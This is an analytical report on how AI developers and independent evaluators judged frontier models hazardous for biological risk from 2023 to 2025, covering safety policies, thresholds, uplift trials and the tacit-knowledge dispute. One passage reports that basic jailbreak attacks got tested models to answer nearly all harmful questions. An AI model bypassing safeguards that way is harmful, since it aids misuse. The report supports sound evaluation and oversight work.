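# When AI developers and independent evaluators judged models hazardous, 2023 to 2026

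## Who assesses dangerous capabilities, and how their conclusions can be compared

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Since 2023, the largest of these companies have published safety policies that name the abilities they are worried about and promise stronger protections once a model has them. Government institutes, non-profit groups and biosecurity specialists examine many of the same models and publish their own conclusions. The companies and outside evaluators often answer slightly different questions, which makes it hard to tell who noticed a danger first.

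In this report, a *developer* is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the main ones. An *independent evaluator* is a body outside the developer that tests models or reviews evidence about them, whether or not the developer gives it access. A *threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. A *flag* is a developer's public statement that a model has reached a threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out.

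### How a safety policy works

A developer's policy starts by naming a domain, such as biology or hacking, and describing how harm might occur there. The developer uses that description to set a threshold, tests its models against it, decides whether a model has crossed it, and applies safeguards if so. Anthropic (2026) calls this an if-then commitment. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights need protecting because a thief could remove the developer's built-in protections.

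Assessors have the most room to disagree when they turn test results into a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, each new frontier model goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability in question. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. The group then sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, who may reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

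Test scores inform the decision but don't settle it. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, so an outsider could rerun every test, get the same results, and in good faith reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave similar room for judgment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the 2026 version of that company's policy, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

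### The three main policies

Anthropic's framework came first, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them.

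Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. In October 2024, it redefined "AI Safety Level" (ASL) to mean a set of safeguards instead of a class of model. The same revision replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below the capability threshold. Once Anthropic can no longer make that case, it must apply stronger safeguards, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

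OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which tracked four categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) and graded each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored High or below. The April 2025 version kept only the top two grades. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category.

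Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) defines "Critical Capability Levels" (CCLs) as the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The initial domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a CCL.

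An *early-warning threshold* is a lower mark of this sort, set to give notice before the capability of concern arrives. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls it an "alert threshold". A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL, and if the company judges that the model is still far from it, the company may move the alert threshold. (The same version added "Tracked Capability Levels", for harms that are significant but less than severe.) Nobody yet knows how far below the real threshold such a mark should be. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but a year later Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict buffers with any confidence.

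Other companies have adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve published policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. Each developer still sets its own thresholds, however. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets the new legal requirements, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

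### The independent evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It compares models with experts on written questions and sets them capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string. It also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a chain of attack steps. In other studies, it measures people working with a model or tries to defeat developers' safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the national standards agency. Both often test models before release.

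METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that tests agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR also reviews the risk reports that developers write about their own models. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it gave what Anthropic called "substantial advice" on the company's 2023 policy, one of the policies behind those reports.

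Epoch AI, a research group, mostly reanalyses public evidence. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what biological testing eight developers had and had not published. Two other organisations study biological risk more directly. RAND, a large American research organisation, has run analyses that together cover over 30 language models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, created the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what has gone wrong in a virus experiment. Developers use that test in their own assessments, so a company's judgement that a model is hazardous may rest partly on an outsider's work.

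Ho and Berg argue that outside evaluators are useful because a developer that finds a dangerous capability makes extra work for itself, which gives it some reason to test lightly or report little. But outsiders may not get the newest models before release, and they test less often than the companies do. Some have also withheld the names of the models they tested, so nobody else can match the results to a product.

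Developers also largely control outside evaluators' access. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to bringing in third parties when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic requires itself to seek outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a governance role at the company, can request a review at other times.

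### Measurements and verdicts

Much of the evidence concerns *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differed by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate in the other group.

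AISI's trial measured how much models helped participants write protocols. To conclude from this that a model had crossed a threshold, one would have to decide whether writing a protocol is a fair stand-in for making a weapon, and whether the effect is big enough to count under the policy's wording. AISI decided neither, and presented its report as a picture of trends rather than a comparison of particular models or developers. The same model could also show a different uplift depending on the baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's with a world without generative AI, and AISI's trial with the internet as its participants found it.

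Differences in test conditions also make results harder to compare. OpenAI tries to test versions of its models that almost never refuse, using the best supporting software it has, and even then treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined user might extract. An evaluator with access only to the public product may record a lower score because the model refuses some requests, and that score reflects the safeguards more than the capability.

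A test is *saturated* when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that two of the three public benchmarks most common in developers' biological assessments had largely saturated. They also noted that a poor score is decent evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because written questions leave out much of what happens in a real laboratory. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

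Developers in that position tend to raise a *precautionary flag*, which means the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold but has not proved it. For example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. While still assessing Astra, the company paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

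A precautionary flag can be consistent with a trial that finds no statistically significant effect, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a policy calls for safeguards unless the developer can show that its model less than doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. The model gets top marks on every quick test, and the developer raises a precautionary flag because it cannot rule out a doubling. A university then recruits 60 novices and gives 30 access to the model and 30 access to the internet. Three of the internet group succeed (10%), compared with five of the model group (17%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +24.

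The university is right to report no significant effect. The developer is also right that it cannot rule out the threshold, because a doubling would be a gain of 10 points, which is well inside that interval. A much larger trial could make their conclusions conflict. With 1,500 people in each group and success rates of 10% and 11%, the interval would shrink to about −1 to +3 points, and a developer that kept the model flagged would need some other reason.

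### Putting the conclusions in order

To tell whether the developer or an outside evaluator came first, one needs three dates for each case: when the testing took place, when the developer flagged the model, and when the outside conclusion appeared. These dates can be very close together, as when OpenAI published its notice about Astra on 7 August 2026, having reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the preceding few days. Outside work usually has longer gaps. The UK AI Security Institute says models first beat its PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, but its report covers models from as late as October 2025, so going by the publication date would put that event well over a year too late. Laboratory trials are slower still, so a null result on last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. Anthropic complained that more powerful models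 are already available by the time a trial finishes.

An outside assessment is *ahead* if the evaluator concluded before the developer did that a model had reached a level of concern, and *behind* if it concluded this later or not at all. Both labels apply only if the evaluator judged whether the level had been reached. It would be unfair to count an evaluator as late if it published only a measurement, which may still be the best evidence available.

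Developers also change their thresholds, so each case has to be read alongside the version of the policy in force at the time. OpenAI's policy graded models on persuasion in 2024 but stopped doing so in April 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the self-replication abilities in its original ASL-3 definition did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards, and made them a checkpoint that prompts further testing instead.

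Private communication is the hardest factor to account for when working out who identified a hazard first. An evaluator with early access may warn a developer weeks before either publishes anything, and the developer may then announce the finding first. Public dates show the order of the announcements, which may differ from the order in which the evaluator and the developer learned of the hazard.

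## Biological risk from the models of 2023 and 2024

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years (by mid-2025 to mid-2026), AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He said existing models could supply some of the specialist knowledge such an attack needs, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from their progress, he saw a substantial risk that later models would supply all of it.

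Six months after Amodei spoke, two controlled studies found that the models of 2023 gave would-be attackers little or no help. Those results are consistent with his warning, which was about future models. Most developers and outside evaluators reached a similar conclusion in 2024, agreeing that the models then on sale added little biological risk.

### The two studies of January 2024

RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came out first. It cited Amodei's testimony among the concerns that made a test worthwhile. RAND ran a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three each had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario,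 one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main outcome was "viability", the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, which is low when either score is very low. For example, one team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was only 2.37.

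The internet-only teams' plans scored 3.52 on average and the chatbot teams' plans 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if chatbots made no difference. None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not assist with planning a biological attack.

That conclusion is stronger than data from twelve teams can support. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true effect were at least about one and a half points. A gain that big would move the average internet-only plan from needing substantial revision to having several modest flaws.

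The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. One of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their teams might have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, which could have produced a null result regardless of what the models could do.

Three extra teams, all with chatbots, showed how much a team's score depended on its members. Two that knew little about biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of experienced language-model users, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, its plan skipped a round of expert discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The third team's success seems to have come mostly from careful reading of the scientific literature, with little help from its skill with language models.

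OpenAI released the results of a larger trial on 31 January 2024, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The trial recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary one. Participants worked alone, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, on five research tasks about the steps from having the idea for a biological threat to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

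With GPT-4, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for the biologists and 0.41 higher for the students. The model did not make people faster, and innovation scores were low in every group.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, which is standard practice because some comparisons will look significant by luck. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and the usual correction for that many would lower the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI said in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone.

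OpenAI also conceded that the trial could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, a test at the usual significance cutoff of 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a cutoff of 0.001, the effect would have to exceed one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. OpenAI argued that such a strict cutoff suits fields where false alarms are the main worry, but that in a safety test a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. It described its result as "at most a mild uplift" and suggested that it may have seen a larger effect than RAND did because it used an unrestricted model and a larger sample.

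Other assessments from the period reached similar conclusions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) quotes a US government commission on biotechnology that concluded in January that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. The review also reports that Anthropic found "minor uplift" from Claude 3, without saying whether the uplift was statistically significant. The one dissenting study it lists, from 2023, had students with no scientific training use chatbots to plan an attack, and concluded that the models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. That study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show what the chatbots added.

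These assessments were less independent than they look because, according to the same review, Gryphon Scientific was involved in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies. That March, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive, and the sample sizes justify his caution. The two studies are decent evidence that the models of 2023 did not greatly improve an attacker's prospects, but weak evidence against a smaller gain. Both tested only planning, so they provide no evidence about laboratory work.

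### What government testers found

The UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran its first published tests in April 2024 on five models already in public use, and reported the results that May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The models answered more than 600 unpublished questions on biology and chemistry in their own words. Human experts with doctorates or relevant work experience also answered questions, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each.

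Most of the models did about as well as the experts. One gave incomplete answers more often, and another was marginally weaker. Results varied by topic. One model beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology, while some invented function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots. The human comparison was limited because only two or three experts answered each question in some areas. The automated grader agreed with human graders less well than they agreed with each other, and the disagreements were mainly about which answers deserved partial credit.

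The safeguards did not stop users from getting this knowledge. In a separate test of four of the models, UK AISI found that fairly basic attacks got each of them to comply with almost every harmful question within five attempts. The attacks did not substantially reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects. A determined user in 2024 could therefore have got more from a chatbot than RAND's frustrated teams did.

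These results cannot be matched to developers' ratings because UK AISI withheld the models' names. No developer had flagged a public model for biological risk by then, and UK AISI did not argue that any should have. It said that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe", so the May 2024 results do not show it judging models hazardous earlier or later than developers did.

The UK AI Security Institute later claimed that models were already beating its biologists in early 2024, and this claim is a little stronger. The institute uses two sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, on which the experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models were slower to improve in chemistry.

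The milestone was modest. A model that matched the experts in biology would have scored about 38% on questions that the institute had designed to be hard. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61%. "Better than a PhD" was true in both years, but the models of 2025 were far more useful to someone who could not check the answers. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that knowledge alone is also far from enough to match the help that a trained researcher gives in a laboratory.

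In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December. They shared initial findings with each developer first. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models, so the only public biology results from these tests are US AISI's.

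US AISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology, with scores from PhD-level scientists for comparison. For the questions on sequences and cloning, it also gave the models programming tools, because the human experts had been able to use software. US AISI and UK AISI reported the Claude results in November 2024 and the o1 results in December 2024.

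| Subject (number of questions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with experts | o1 compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences (600) | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Planning molecular cloning (33) | Much weaker | Weaker |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols (108) | Much weaker | Weaker |
| Reading scientific figures (181) | Much weaker | Weaker |
| Reading tables of data (244) | Similar | Similar |

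The scores depended heavily on how US AISI ran the tests. Tools improved both models' scores on the sequence questions. When US AISI ran each cloning question 20 times and took o1's most common answer, o1 matched the experts. o1 usually did worse when US AISI removed the answer choices from some of the sequence questions, although many of its wrong answers were off by only one. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, and they warned that a better-optimised version might score higher.

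Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet under its ASL-2 safeguards, the level it already applied to its models. US AISI's results are consistent with that decision, since the model trailed the experts on three of five subjects, including protocol troubleshooting, which is among the most relevant to misuse. But the results don't confirm the decision, because LAB-Bench tests general research skills and US AISI did not ask about weapons. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test, on which virologists average 22.1% in their own specialities, substantially more informative.

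OpenAI rated o1 Medium for chemical and biological threats, one grade below the High rating that would have blocked release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reported that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had given the same rating to o1-preview, an earlier version released in September 2024.

OpenAI's own evidence was more worrying than US AISI's. OpenAI asked 46 biologists to compare answers from a version of o1 without the final safety training with answers from human experts, chosen from the best responses in an earlier study. The biologists preferred o1's answers 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% for how easy they would be to carry out in a laboratory. In another exercise, six biologists used o1 for a week to answer questions about biological threats, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Two said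 it gave them information they would not have found online.

These results are compatible with o1's weaker scores on LAB-Bench, because choosing the right fix for a protocol is a different task from writing a full answer that a specialist finds convincing. But in December 2024 the developer was publishing stronger evidence of biological capability than the outside evaluators were. US AISI said that, without better tests and laboratory studies, it remained uncertain how o1's abilities might translate into real-world risk. It neither disputed nor endorsed the Medium rating.

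OpenAI was more confident, saying that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. But none of the tests it listed put a non-expert in a laboratory. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence had already objected, after the release of o1-preview, that OpenAI's test results did not clearly show that the model couldn't help novices.

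### The dispute over tacit knowledge

OpenAI's claim about non-experts rests on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through hands-on practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced virologist may see at a glance that a culture is failing but struggle to explain how they know. If making a weapon depends on such skill, a novice cannot learn it from a model that produces only text, however good its answers are.

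Peppin and colleagues made a broader version of this argument. Information is only an early link in a chain that also includes getting materials, working in a suitable laboratory, producing the pathogen and spreading it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Even if a model made the information much easier to get, they argue, an attack might remain unlikely because the later steps are so hard. They concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. (Several of them worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models.)

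The skeptics were right that nobody had shown a danger. The early studies were small, companies left out important details of their methods, and no one had measured how better information affects the later steps of an attack. That last gap also weakens the skeptics' case, because nobody had tested whether those steps would stop an attacker who had a model's help.

The paper's claim that language models do not "meaningfully increase" the risk goes further than the evidence. It relies on non-significant results from RAND and OpenAI studies that could easily have missed a moderate effect. None of the studies in the paper's table tested a model newer than Claude 3, although the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview were already available. According to the table's caption, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's estimate was a slight decrease,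 and the table itself lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about models of the same generation. They released the paper in June 2025, and RAND published it that December. They argue that companies underestimate the risk in their safety assessments because they assume that tacit knowledge is essential to developing biological weapons. They also argue that the usual benchmarks fail to capture how much a model can help both novices and people who already have some skill.

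Their case against tacit knowledge begins with historical examples, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training in the chemistry. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and take these as a sign that text can convey more of the work than most assessments assume. They use such cases to list "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words.

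Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus in a laboratory, and they conclude that the models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

The historical argument shows that people can overcome the tacit knowledge barrier, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. We can learn little from a famous success about how many others tried and failed, and making explosives requires different skills from growing viruses. The record of biological terrorism suggests that the barriers are high, whatever they are. The 2024 RAND study counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, and the median death toll was zero.

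A different weakness of the conversations with the models is that Brent, a molecular biologist, could tell a good answer from a bad one and knew what to ask next. A novice might not have managed either. The RAND and OpenAI studies had also compared people with a model to people with only the internet, and this exercise did not. In its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI was surprised by how easily participants found step-by-step protocols online, even for quite dangerous pathogens, so a model can give accurate guidance and still add little. People can't ask a web page follow-up questions, but Brent and McKelvey would need a trial to show how much difference that makes.

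Some evidence does support them. The UK AI Security Institute first saw models write feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, and it later confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the protocols from its tests worked. The biologists' preference for o1's answers on ease of execution is further support. By the end of 2024, the written part of the work was probably no longer much of an obstacle. This evidence did not show whether a novice could carry out the instructions, which a laboratory trial examined in 2026.

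Brent and McKelvey's complaint about benchmarks applies better to US AISI's tests than to OpenAI's. US AISI compared models with experts but did not study people using them. OpenAI studied how much help experts got, and rated o1 Medium because of it. Its disagreement with Brent and McKelvey was about people with less training. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model counted as High if it gave someone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a biological threat. If Brent and McKelvey are right, GPT-4o may already have met that standard, and OpenAI should not have released it without stronger safeguards.

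Among the outside evaluators of these models, Brent and McKelvey most clearly judged that a dangerous level had already been reached. They did so in June 2025, when all three models had been on the market for more than seven months. Meta had also made the weights of Llama 3.1 405B available for download, so it could not recall the copies people already had. Brent and McKelvey call for better benchmarks but concede that it may already be too late for these to make a meaningful difference.

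## The first biological flags: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini in 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each flagged a model for biological risk for the first time. All three flags were precautionary, because no company had shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon. In an outside test that April, a publicly available model had already outperformed expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

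### OpenAI's warning in February

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In early 2025 it ran on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, a safety report dated 25 February 2025, rated the tool Medium for chemical and biological threats, the same rating as o1, because both could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. This time OpenAI added that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That ability would raise their rating to High, which OpenAI expected to happen "in the near future".

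The results behind this warning were mixed. On 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio about troubleshooting virology experiments, a version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62%, compared with about 41% for GPT-4o and an average of 40% for humans. On questions about tacit knowledge, it scored up to 72%, which beat most biologists with doctorates but fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80%. When it had to explain in its own words what had gone wrong in a common laboratory protocol, it scored at most 28%, while the median expert scored 42%. Specialists who tried the tool told OpenAI that it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat.

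OpenAI's statement was a forecast, so it doesn't count as a flag. But almost five months before it first treated a product as High, the company was publicly saying that it expected to reach its threshold.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio released its Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which ask what has gone wrong in an experiment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full set, 172 of which include images. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to Ho and Berg, the writers aimed for practical problems whose answers are not on the internet, and many questions deliberately call for tacit knowledge. Some questions are so specialised that they approach the limit of what experts agree on.

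In the version of the test that SecureBio recommends, each question presents several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true one and no false ones. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, so a guesser would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary question with five options.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, almost twice as much.

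OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below High in every category. OpenAI repeated its February warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. In an outside test the same month, however, o3 did much better than specialists.

These conclusions are compatible, because the test measures how well a model answers questions that a virologist has framed, while OpenAI's threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with the model. A novice might not notice that an experiment had failed, or might be unable to fix it. o3 also did less well on OpenAI's other tests. On the open-ended protocol questions, only one version of the model, with web access and without safety training, beat the median expert, and OpenAI later lowered that version's score after removing more cases where the model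 might have found answers online.

OpenAI was also using a version of SecureBio's questions that was no longer very informative. Each question had a single right answer, and even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had passed the human average of 40%. Google DeepMind also used an earlier single-answer version, while Anthropic used the stricter scoring. A statement that a model "beat the virologists" could therefore mean different things in different companies' reports.

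### What experts had expected

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gives some idea of what the virology result might mean for the risk of an attack. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities.

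The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

Most of the experts thought models would reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives a median forecast of after 2030 for matching the top team. The institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. The typical respondent's forecast, made only months earlier, was therefore off by more than five years.

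The survey is better evidence that specialists were underestimating the pace of progress than of the size of the risk. It does not establish that the risk had become 1.5% in April. The experts were imagining a capability that most of them thought was years away, and they may have pictured it arriving with models that were much stronger in other ways. On learning that o3 had shown this capability, some might have decided that the test was easier than they had assumed and lowered their estimate of the danger.

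The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added danger. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If they are right, a precautionary flag could do a lot of good even when the evidence for it is weak, provided it leads to safeguards that work.

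### Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not used before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with "basic STEM backgrounds" to get, make or use them. Anthropic had in mind someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

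Anthropic made part of the decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had test results for the model. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to apply stronger protections to its next top model even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that it could have them working in good time and start improving them. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

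In the most informative test, Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy with biosecurity staff, marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Participants had | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
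|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create "significant additional risk". Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. Anthropic also noted that every participant's plan contained critical failures.

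The trial's small size supports Anthropic's caution. The company did not explain what its ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6 times, so the true effect could easily have been above 2.8.

The upper mark is harder to make sense of because, as Ho and Berg noticed, five times the internet-only score would be 125%. Anthropic also expressed the mark as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the assisted group's score. The two marks would then be the same, since going from 1 to 5 is a gain of 4, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. If it meant simple subtraction, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%. Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, even flawless plans would have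 produced an uplift of only 4, and no model could have crossed the upper mark in this trial.

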